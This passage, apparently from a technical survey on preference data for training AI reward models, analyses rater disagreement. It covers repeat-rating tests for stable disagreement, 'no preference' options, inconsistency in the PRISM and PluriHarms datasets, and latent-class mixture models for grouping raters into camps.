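One objection to perspectivism is that it preserves misreadings and careless clicks along with real differences. Basile and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and list separating these from genuine subjectivity as an open problem. They reply that mistakes can be informative, since a model that learns where raters tend to go wrong could be used to warn of them, and that majority voting also produces mistakes. DICES-350 gives some idea of how many, since its safety experts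 disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, usually because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

Developers have good reason to store every rater's label, because they can still compute the majority later, and they can't recover individual answers if they keep only the majority. The case for training on every label is weaker, because the reward model would also learn from raters' accidental errors.

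Some filtering is therefore necessary, but filtering on the answers themselves can remove a camp. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for signs of low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is fairly safe evidence of carelessness, but a rater with a very high or very low threshold for danger might sincerely give every conversation the same label.

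The inference dataset includes a better check. Four raters labelled each item and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation was valid, including their own. A label was probably a mistake if the rater rejects their own explanation for it. If the rater still accepts the explanation but the other three reject it, the disagreement is probably real. The second round took 7,732 judgments for 1,933 explanations. The shared task used only the first round.

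Repeating items would take less work. DICES-350 contains 43,050 rows, exactly one for each rater and conversation, so no rater judged the same conversation twice. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere belief from noise. Showing each rater 20 of the conversations again could have helped with this and would have added about 6% to their work.

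## Testing whether a disagreement is stable or noise

If raters split 58–42 on the vaccine item, new raters would probably split the same way, which would not explain the disagreement. Asking the same raters again would show whether each of them sticks to one response. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what such repeats can show and what a developer can learn by letting raters say they have no preference.

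### What one round of votes leaves open

Their model gives each rater a stable type, which can stand for anything lasting about that person, such as a hidden prior, a value or a reading of the criterion. Each time a rater sees the item, they prefer A or B with probabilities that depend on their type, and otherwise have no preference. If the form forces a choice, a rater with no preference picks A or B with equal probability.

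Three numbers then describe each item. The net preference, μ, is A's share of the votes minus B's, which is 0.16 for the vaccine item. The stable variance, τ, measures how much raters' usual answers differ. The no-preference share, α, is how often raters have no preference.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ but not τ or α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a given μ is consistent with every combination of τ and α in which α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². For the vaccine item, α could be anything from 0 to 84%, and τ anything from 0 to 0.974. Collecting more votes doesn't narrow these ranges. If two populations produce the same vote shares, any test that uses only the votes will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time.

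The table shows four populations that all give A 58% of the votes.

| Population | Different raters disagree | Same rater disagrees with themselves | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps with a 10% slip rate (the running example) | 48.7% | 18% | 0.614 | 0% |
| Every rater picks A 58% of the time | 48.7% | 48.7% | 0 | 0% |
| 16% always pick A, 84% have no preference | 48.7% | 42% | 0.134 | 84% |
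| 40% always pick A, 24% always pick B, 36% have no preference | 48.7% | 18% | 0.614 | 36% |

### Comparing raters with themselves

We can find τ from repeat ratings using an identity. Let p be the probability that a particular rater picks A on any one viewing of the item. p can differ between raters, but we assume that each rater's p stays fixed and that their second answer doesn't depend on their first.

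A rater contradicts themselves by picking A and then B, or B and then A, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Writing E for the average over raters, the rate of self-contradiction is

D_same = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]

Two different raters have unrelated values of p, so they disagree at the rate

D_diff = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])²

Subtracting gives

D_diff − D_same = 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²) = 2 × variance of p

Saravanan and colleagues score A as +1 and B as −1. A rater's average answer is then 2p − 1, and its variance, τ, is four times the variance of p. Therefore

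D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

In the running example, p is 0.9 for 60% of raters and 0.1 for the rest. Two different raters disagree 48.7% of the time, and a rater disagrees with themselves 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The gap is 30.7 percentage points, and τ is twice that, or 0.614. This is 63% of the total variance of the votes (0.974), the same share that camp explained earlier. If every rater instead picked A with probability 0.58, both rates would be 48.7% and τ would be 0.

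Abercrombie and colleagues found a 25% self-contradiction rate, which would leave room for a lot of stable disagreement. On an item that splits raters evenly, different raters disagree 50% of the time, so a 25% self-contradiction rate would mean a τ of 0.5, half the maximum.

Hidden assumptions can still affect ratings when τ is zero. Suppose every rater pictures a lay reader on 60% of occasions and a student on the other 40%, depending on what they have been doing that day. With the usual slips, each of them picks A 58% of the time, as in the second row of the table. The raters don't divide into camps, but they are still guessing who is asking, so naming the asker would make them more consistent.

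### What a "no preference" option adds

Repeats can't separate the first and last rows of the table, because both populations give the same vote shares and the same rates of disagreement. In the last row, though, 36% of the raters have no preference and are choosing at random. They would press a "no preference" button if the form offered one, while nobody in the running example would. The button alone can't separate the first two rows, so a developer needs both repeats and the button to determine μ, τ and α.

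This result assumes that raters without a preference press the button when it is available and otherwise choose each response with equal probability. The second assumption matters for ordinary forced-choice data. Suppose 42% of raters prefer B, and the other 58% have no preference and always click the response on the left. If the form always puts A on the left, A gets 58% of the votes though no rater prefers it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the developer doesn't know how undecided raters choose, forced choices don't even determine the net preference. Shuffling the order of the responses fixes this example, but it wouldn't help if undecided raters favoured the longer response.

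A single button for both ties and missing context merges different reasons for pressing it. Saravanan and colleagues show that it gives only the total, whereas separate buttons give the share for each, which is another reason to offer them separately. Repeating the item with both buttons also shows whether the same people press the same button each time. If some raters press the missing-context button both times, they consistently notice that the prompt leaves something out, and a developer could ask them what it is.

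### How many repeats the test needs

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many judgments are enough to classify an item reliably. They set thresholds for τ and α, and define the margin as the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. For one item with a margin of 0.2 and 95% confidence, their bound on the number of repeat pairs is

(32 / 0.2²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 3,830

It also asks for about 15,300 single votes and 240 votes cast with the no-preference option.

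These numbers are enough for any population that fits the model, so they are much larger than most cases require. For the vaccine item, about 60 repeat pairs would usually put the estimate of τ within 0.2 of its true value. About 20 would usually be enough to show that τ isn't zero, because a rater's two answers correlate at 0.63. Ordinary preference data has only a handful of raters per item, too few to provide even 20 pairs, so real tests have to pool items. Pooling is easy because the identity holds for each item separately, so the average gap between the two rates is half the average τ.

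However, pooling unlike items can hide a camp. If one item in 26 had a τ of 0.614 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.024, and the two rates of disagreement would differ by only 1.2 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small would take thousands of repeats. Pooling works better when the items seem to leave the same thing unspecified.

Averaging the product of each rater's two answers and subtracting the square of the observed net preference underestimates τ when each item has few votes. With four votes on the vaccine item, the estimate would be too low by 0.24 on average, and pooling more items wouldn't remove the error. Counting disagreements between pairs of different raters avoids this error.

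The paper's experiments use only synthetic data generated from its own model. In one, 360 simulated items each needed one of three treatments: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking for more information. Anonymous votes did about as well as chance. Repeats alone missed the items that needed more information, and no-preference answers alone couldn't distinguish noise from stable disagreement. Repeats and no-preference answers together identified all three reliably. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real raters behave as the model assumes.

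### Answers without a preference behind them

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

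A constructed preference is one that a person forms only when asked. It can depend on the wording of the question, as when people choose differently if told of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. It can also depend on the form of the answer. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people chose one option over another but then gave a higher value to the one they had rejected. A developer who combines pairwise choices with ratings could therefore get conflicting preferences from the same careful rater.

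In a repeat test, a rater with a non-attitude who picks at random contradicts themselves half the time and adds nothing to τ. A rater with a constructed preference may fall in between. For example, someone who chooses A 75% of the time contradicts themselves 37.5% of the time but still leans towards A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a lean can be reasonable if it reflects changing weights on legitimate considerations, but they object if it depends on wording or on which response came first. A simple repeat can't separate these cases because it measures only how often raters contradict themselves.

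### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM's slider ratings and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset included planned repeats, so the researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of within-rater differences.

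| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of prompts (1 is identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56% | 37% |

These rates are poor estimates of how often raters change their minds. The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile, because an appendix reports that 55% of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. That rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the researchers require a similarity of 0.6 or identical prompts. If the measure captured raters contradicting themselves, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike.

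A likely reason is that the responses differ. Kirk and colleagues had participants score up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, and someone who scores a good answer above a bad one isn't being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues' filtering supports this explanation. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in their main analysis, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses.

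The PluriHarms rate has a different problem because it comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, a rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

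Raters as a group also scored the second wording lower, by 15 points on average, so some of this apparent contradiction came from a shared reaction to the wording rather than random variation in individual raters. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### The 44 identical repeats

The closest thing to a true repeat test is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classified its likely cause.

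| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

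The greeting is a convincing example, because it is hard to think of a preference that would explain scores across the whole scale. The neutral answer about Kanye West could reasonably seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. But the 44 cases don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, which left out every repeat on which a rater was consistent.

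Some of the cases may not involve separate occasions. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses that the same model had generated to the same message. For a short, conventional reply, the model could easily have produced the same text twice. A participant who saw identical responses side by side and gave them different scores may have placed the slider carelessly, so the difference would be weak evidence about whether their preferences last.

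Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight on factual questions. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly results from their method, because they used the type of content to help decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

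### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would train on. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much that rater's scores varied within random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

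Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores had some structure. The ratios formed a continuous range, without a separate cluster of bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted them. Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

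That figure comes from simulated panels of five raters, where a few different votes can easily change a panel's verdict. An appendix gives counts instead. 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The simulation didn't include a randomly chosen half for comparison.

The measure is also questionable as a test of stability because it compares scores for different prompts. A person who rates everything about privacy at 20 gets a very low ratio, while a person who notices that some privacy requests are harmless and others are dangerous gets a higher one. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore remove careful people. It could also remove a group of raters who share a view, since raters with high ratios tended to see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether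 such filtering improves reward models.

### What else can make answers stable

A rater who consistently misreads the criterion passes the repeat test, because the test uses only each rater's probability of picking A, not the reason for it. If the 40% who favour B in the running example expected a lay reader but took "helpful" to mean "informative", every number in the first row of the table would be the same. Distinguishing misreadings from hidden priors requires other evidence (see "Finding out which assumption divides the groups").

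Memory is a more serious problem because it can make noise look stable. The identity assumes that a rater's second answer is a fresh judgment. If raters sometimes recognise the item and repeat their earlier choice, they contradict themselves less often.

Suppose raters remember their first answer and give it again on 30% of repeated questions. In the population where everyone picks A 58% of the time, self-contradiction falls from 48.7% to 34.1%. Different raters still disagree 48.7% of the time, and the gap of 14.6 points implies a τ of 0.29 when the true value is 0. In the running example, the same amount of recall raises τ from 0.61 to 0.72. Memory therefore distorts the result most when answers are noisy, which is when developers most need the test to be accurate.

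Ghafouri and colleagues advise placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat to prevent direct recall, but they don't measure how much raters still remember. A longer wait reduces recall but gives raters more time to change their assumptions. A nurse who starts teaching students might make a different assumption a few months later, and the test would count that change as noise.

### A repeat protocol

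The design below builds on the previous section's proposal to have the same 100 raters judge the same 100 items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This design uses somewhat more because it repeats two kinds of item.

1. Choose about 20 clear items, on which any attentive rater should prefer the same response, and about 80 that leave the reader unspecified. The clear items measure slips, and the others measure stable disagreement. Leave out greetings and other exchanges on which people are unlikely to have a preference.
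2. Show each rater all of the clear items again, along with 20 of the others chosen at random. With 100 raters, this takes 4,000 extra judgments, or 10% of a budget of 40,000.
3. Wait at least several days, and don't show raters their earlier answers. If the repeats have to be in the same session, put as many items as possible before them. Adding a second group of repeats after a longer wait would help to reveal the effect of memory, since a sharp rise in self-contradiction would suggest that early repeats relied on recall.
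4. Shuffle the left–right order afresh each time. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response would look perfectly stable if the order never changed, and would contradict themselves every time if it always reversed. With a random order, they contradict themselves half the time, as noise should.
5. Offer "equally good" and "can't say without knowing more" on both occasions. Score A as 1, B as −1 and either of the other answers as 0. The covariance between raters' first and second scores for an item then gives τ directly.
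6. Use the clear items to check for carelessness. Flagging anyone who contradicts themselves on eight or more of the 20 would catch about 87% of people who click at random, and would wrongly flag about 2% of raters with the running example's slip rate. Don't apply this rule to the other items, because a careful rater who is torn between two readers may contradict themselves often.
7. Average τ over items of the same kind. The 2,000 repeats of unclear items would fix the average to within about 0.04 if they were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because each rater contributes 20 of them, so estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole raters.

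Each unclear item would receive about 25 repeats, enough to pick out promising items but not to estimate their τ accurately. If none of the 80 items had stable disagreement, two or three would probably still have an estimated τ above 0.35 by chance. A developer should therefore repeat the items with the highest estimates before treating them as evidence of camps.

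## Grouping raters with latent-class models

A repeat test can show that raters differ in stable ways, but it doesn't show which raters share the same assumptions. A latent-class model can estimate these groups by finding raters who tend to answer alike, and each estimated group is called a latent class. The oldest widely used model of rater disagreement also has latent classes, but it sorts items into classes instead of raters, so it makes raters in a minority group look incompetent.

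### One true answer per item

Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patient records when the true entries are unknown, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that every rater has their own table of error rates. Fitting alternates between using the current error rates to calculate the probability that each label is the true one and using those probabilities to update the error rates. Developers conventionally score a rater by their average probability of giving the true label, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes.

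Suppose three raters from the lay-reader camp and two from the student camp judge many items like the vaccine one, with the plain response sometimes labelled A and sometimes B. The Dawid-Skene model can fit their answers by treating the plain response as always correct, which gives the lay-reader raters an accuracy of 90% and the student raters 10%. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is still informative, so the model counts a student rater's vote for B as evidence for A. If A is the plain response and all five vote as their camp usually does, each vote multiplies the odds on A by nine. Together, the five votes raise even odds to 59,049 to 1, even though the raters split three to two.

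A second solution, in which the technical response is always correct and the lay-reader raters are bad, fits the same data equally well. Developers usually start the fitting from majority votes, which selects the solution that favours the larger group. The student raters therefore score low because of the starting point and the assumption that there is only one correct answer.

The problem is harder to see on a mixed set of items. If half the items don't specify the reader and everyone agrees on the rest apart from slips, a student rater's accuracy is the average of 90% and 10%, which is 50%. Someone who clicks at random gets the same score, so a developer who removed raters with such scores would also remove the student camp.

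*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports this behaviour on the DICES safety ratings. The Dawid-Skene model treated legitimate disagreement as rater incompetence and concentrated its probability on "unsafe". It did so with both sparse and dense labels, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. The paper acknowledges that this is a flaw only if the disagreement is worth keeping. Someone who thinks each conversation is either safe or unsafe could see the same output as a success.

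One way to relax the assumption of a single true label is to let each group have its own. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues that estimates labels and rater competence separately for each demographic subpopulation. The developer has to know the groups beforehand, and demographics are usually a poor guide to which raters share a hidden assumption.

Models for preference data can also make the single-truth assumption. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models chatbot users who choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. It assumes that a user picks the stronger model's response with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of the population that prefers it and η runs from 0 for a careless user to 1 for an attentive one. Since η can't be negative, the method would classify a user who reliably prefers the weaker model's plainer style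 as careless and discard their answers.

### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

To find camps, a developer can make the class a hidden property of the rater and use the items to measure it. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models gives each class its own scores. If class k makes up a share π_k of raters, and P_k is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from that class's scores, then

likelihood of one rater's answers = Σ π_k × Π P_k(answer), with the sum over classes and the product over that rater's answers

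Fitting the model means finding the shares and scores that maximise the sum of the raters' log-likelihoods. Each rater's likelihood multiplies the probabilities of their answers within each class before summing over classes, because a rater stays in one class for every item. A model that drew a new class for each answer could not capture any link between two answers from the same rater.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard way to fit the model:

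1. Choose the number of classes and a different starting guess for each. If all the classes start with the same scores, every rater fits all of them equally well and the classes never separate.
2. Expectation step: for each rater, multiply each class's share by the probability that the class gives to all of the rater's answers. Divide by the total over classes to get the rater's membership probabilities.
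3. Maximisation step: set each class's share to the average membership probability. Then refit each class's scores to everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that class.
4. Repeat the expectation and maximisation steps until the likelihood stops rising. With exact updates, it never falls.

Suppose two classes have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and pick A with probability 0.9 and 0.1 on each of four items. One rater answers A, A, B, A. The expectation step gives

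class 1: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.04374

class 2: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00036

The probability that the rater belongs to the first class is 0.04374 / (0.04374 + 0.00036), or 0.992. Under the model, the single B was probably a slip. A rater who picks each response twice still has a 0.6 probability of belonging to the first class, because both classes are equally likely to produce those answers. If a developer assigns every rater to the more probable class, about 2.3% are misclassified.

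In practice, the developer doesn't know the shares or choice probabilities. The table shows EM finding them from a poor starting guess, with enough raters that chance doesn't affect the result.

| Round | Share of class 1 | Class 1 picks A | Class 2 picks A | Membership of the A, A, B, A rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.692 |
| 1 | 56% | 80% | 31% | 0.861 |
| 2 | 57% | 90% | 16% | 0.968 |
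| 4 | 59% | 91% | 11% | 0.989 |
| True values | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0.992 |

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies the same steps to language models. Each class has its own copy of the model, which the maximisation step trains by direct preference optimisation on the weighted comparisons. Other methods, such as MiCRo, learn a mixture inside a neural reward model (see "Building a reward model that represents the groups").

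### How many answers identify the classes

EM always returns a set of classes, even when a different set would explain the data equally well. Published results on when the data determine the classes seem to conflict because they assume different numbers of answers per rater.

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for each rater. They prove that if each rater makes only one binary comparison, data from even infinitely many raters don't determine how the weights are distributed. Their counterexample is a population in which half the raters have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite ones, so every pair of responses splits 50–50, whatever the weights are.

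One choice among three responses can be enough. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012), which shows that such choices determine the distribution under these conditions:

- Extreme weights are rare enough. The exact requirement, the Carleman condition, holds for most common distributions, including the normal.
- The features of each response vary over a continuous range that includes zero.
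- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the responses that the rater sees.

PRISM probably breaks the independence condition, since participants wrote their own prompts.

Adding a third response to the vaccine item helps distinguish two opposed camps from indifferent raters. Suppose half the raters prefer response A and half prefer B, each camp chooses its favourite over the other 90% of the time, and the form adds a response halfway between A and B. Every pair still splits 50–50, as it would with indifferent raters. But when raters choose among all three, indifferent raters pick each a third of the time, while the two camps together pick A and B 38% of the time each and the halfway response 23%.

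Asking each rater several binary questions can also identify the classes. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary answers per rater are enough to make r classes generically identifiable, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three answers are enough for two classes, and five for three or four. "Generically" means that the result fails only in special cases with probability zero, such as two classes that answer identically. The theorem assumes that everyone judges the same items, the number of classes is known, and each rater's answers are independent given the rater's class.

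Two answers per rater are too few to identify two classes, because they give a four-cell table with three free numbers, while the model has five unknowns (a class share and four choice probabilities). In the running example, two answers per rater can't distinguish the real camps from two equal-sized camps that pick A 97% and 19% of the time. With three answers, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns. About 16% of raters would then pick A exactly twice under the real camps, compared with 8% under the equal-sized camps, and roughly a hundred raters would usually be enough to detect the difference.

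Having fewer unknowns than free numbers in the data doesn't always mean the data determine the model. Allman and colleagues cite a case from Goodman with three classes and four binary items, where there are 14 unknowns and 15 free numbers, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data. Items on which the camps agree don't help tell them apart, so the three answers must all come from items that divide the camps.

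Both findings are therefore correct. Chidambaram and colleagues' impossibility proof covers raters who make one comparison each, while Allman and colleagues' theorem covers raters who make several. But Chidambaram and colleagues claim in their abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data", which is broader than what they prove. Raheja and Pochhi repeat the claim in their survey without limiting it to one comparison per rater. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, if the person's exact choice probabilities are known. They object that the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features. That is a serious obstacle to measuring each person separately, but identifying a small number of classes takes far fewer answers from each rater.

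A third result seems to contradict the impossibility proof. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry models over at least five responses is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons, even if the data don't show which answers came from the same rater. The theorem allows exceptions, including two equal camps with opposite scores. It also requires that each class follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that the vote share be known for every pair of responses. Preference datasets usually have only a few votes on one pair per prompt, so it is much safer to track which answers came from the same rater.

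| What each rater provides | Assumption about raters | Are the groups identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| One binary comparison | Any distribution of weights | No |
| One binary comparison | Exactly two Bradley-Terry classes, five or more responses | Generically |
| One choice among three | Any distribution that meets the listed conditions | Yes |
| Two binary answers | Two or more classes | No |
| Three binary answers | Two classes | Generically |
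| Five binary answers | Three or four classes | Generically |

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps, using simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made only one choice. For the opposite personalities, models trained on binary choices predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy, and models trained on choices among three options reached 58% for both. That was still far below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained on a large dataset with the true personalities known.

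### Choosing the number of classes

The identifiability theorems for latent classes assume that the number of classes is known, but a developer has to choose it. Adding a class nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the choice needs a penalty or a separate test. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of raters from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter. Suppose 100 raters judge 80 items that all behave like the vaccine item. A second class adds 81 parameters, for a total penalty of 187, but it raises the log-likelihood by about 2,770, so two classes score far better than one.

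Camps that differ less are harder to detect. If one camp picked A 60% of the time and the other 40%, the improvement in fit would probably be under 150 units, and BIC would select one class even though there were two. A model with a single plain-versus-technical weight for each class, instead of a separate score for every item, would need only two extra parameters and would probably detect both camps.

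Latent-class models tend to find too many classes in large datasets. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the model of each class is even slightly wrong, the estimated number of classes grows without limit as data accumulate. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) adds that such modeling errors are common in practice and may be universal. These papers mainly concern other kinds of data, but the same problem can easily arise with raters. If some members of a camp slip 5% of the time and others 20%, a model that assumes one slip rate will eventually split the camp into a careful class and a careless one.

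Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of classes by testing on simulated people whose group was known. Accuracy showed no trend, and they settled on four classes for both datasets based on how strongly the best model favoured a group's preferred responses. One dataset had four groups, but the other had only three personalities. A developer with real raters has no known groups to test on, so a sensible rule is to use the smallest number of classes beyond which predictions of held-out answers stop improving noticeably, without treating that number as a count of the groups that exist.

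### Poor solutions and sparse raters

EM finds a solution near its starting point, but that solution may not be the best one. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to its starting point, and they begin from groups found by k-means, a simpler clustering method. Cai and Li prove that their model avoids the problem under certain assumptions, but it has only one quality number per user, and most mixtures have no such guarantee. The usual precaution is to run EM from 20 or more random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If several starts reach nearly the same likelihood but group the raters differently, the data don't determine the groups. Each run numbers the classes arbitrarily, so the developer must match up the classes before comparing runs.

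Sparse data make poor solutions more likely. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the number of comparisons any method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of responses it scores. MultiPref has about 20,000 responses and 40,000 judgments. A group with 40% of the raters would supply about 16,000 judgments, fewer than one per response, so the model would have to use features of the text to share information between items.

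Raters also need to give enough informative answers to be classified. If the larger class picked A 60% of the time and the smaller class 40%, each answer would change the odds of membership by a factor of only 1.5. A member of the larger class would have to pick A seven more times than B before their probability of belonging to it exceeded 95%, which takes about 35 items on average. Raters with fewer answers should keep their uncertain probabilities, because assigning them to the likelier class would mix the classes and make the estimated difference between them too small.

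### Classes or continuous traits

Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably vary continuously, but defend classes as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. The main alternative places each rater on one or more continuous scales, such as how strongly they favour technical answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the values people assign to responses follow a joint normal distribution. It proves that unlinked pairwise comparisons can't show which preferences are correlated, while choices of the best of three can. Adding a third option therefore helps even when the model doesn't assume separate classes.

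When each rater gives only a few answers, latent classes and continuous traits produce almost identical data. Suppose half the raters in one population pick the plain response 67% of the time and the other half pick it 33% of the time, while rates in a second population are spread evenly from 20% to 80%. The two populations have the same average rate and the same stable variance. If each rater judges five items, 48% of the first population and 49% of the second pick the plain response two or three times. If each judges 20 items, 16% of the first and 24% of the second pick it between nine and eleven times, a difference that would be clear with a few hundred raters. Before describing raters as two groups, a developer should also fit a continuous model and compare how well the two models predict held-out answers.

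### Other differences that look like camps

Raters who rank every response the same way may still use a rating scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with a straight line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Most raters give too few ratings to fit a reliable line, so Raj moves each estimate towards the population average:

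final slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of the rater's own estimate)

For example, if the variance of slopes across raters is 4 and one rater's estimate has an error variance of 12, w is 0.25. If that rater's estimated slope is 8 and the population average is 4, the adjusted slope is 5. Offsets are adjusted the same way.

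On 1,394 PRISM participants, a single line for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100 on held-out ratings. The typical error was 23.7 for separate lines without the correction and 23.3 for Raj's method, which is 8.6% lower than for the single line. Most of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. That part came from knowing how generous each rater is, and the rest depended on the slopes.

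The model picked the response that a rater preferred 68.3% of the time, with or without the correction. This follows from the formula, since a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. A method that clusters raters by their raw ratings could therefore find a "generous" class and a "harsh" class whose members want the same responses. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) avoids this by defining classes by the order of preferences and letting members use different scales. A developer can do the same by converting each rater's scores into comparisons before clustering.

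Comparisons don't remove every difference of this kind. If one class picks response A 90% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, both prefer A, and the second may just be less careful. Classes are better evidence of camps when they favour opposite responses on some items.

Position bias can produce a convincing but false class of raters. If the developer shuffles the left–right order once for each item and shows everyone the same order, raters who always click the left-hand response will agree with one another on every item, and the model will put them in a separate class. Shuffling separately for each rater prevents this. If the data has already been collected and the developer knows the order, they can add a term to the model for each rater's tendency to click left.

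A preference for long answers is harder to handle because it is a real preference, though not a hidden prior. Technical answers are often longer, so the model may group raters who like long answers with those who assume the user is a student. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that variation in response length can distort an estimate of how strongly raters prefer one response, even when their preference is unchanged. Adding a length weight for each rater would remove classes that reflect only length, but it could also remove a class that reflects a shared prior if the technical response is nearly always longer. The developer therefore needs some items on which the technical response is shorter.

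### Checking that the classes are real

Researchers can test a latent-class model on simulated data by keeping the record of which raters judged which items, generating new answers from two known camps, and refitting the model. If it can't recover those camps, it can't be trusted to find similar ones in the real data. They can also simulate raters who differ only in carelessness, scale use or position on a continuum. If the model reports camps as distinct as those it found in the real data, the real-data result is little evidence that separate camps exist.

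One way to test whether raters differ consistently is to shuffle each item's answers at random among the raters who judged it. This preserves the item's vote shares but breaks the link between each person's answers across items. The analyst then fits one-class and two-class models to each of 99 shuffled datasets. If adding the second class improves the fit more on the real data than on any of the shuffled datasets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%. Lasting differences in carelessness or position bias could also produce this result, so the test shows that raters differ but not that they fall into groups with different assumptions.

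One test is to estimate each rater's class from some topics, such as health, and use it to predict their answers on a held-out topic, such as economics. If the running example's camps extended to the new topic, these predictions would be right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 58% for always predicting A. Random held-out items are a weaker test because they may closely resemble the training items. Chidambaram and colleagues, for example, held out new wordings of their opinion questions, not new subjects. If the predictions fail on a new topic, the classes may still be valid for the original topics, but a reward model should apply them only to topics where they predict answers.

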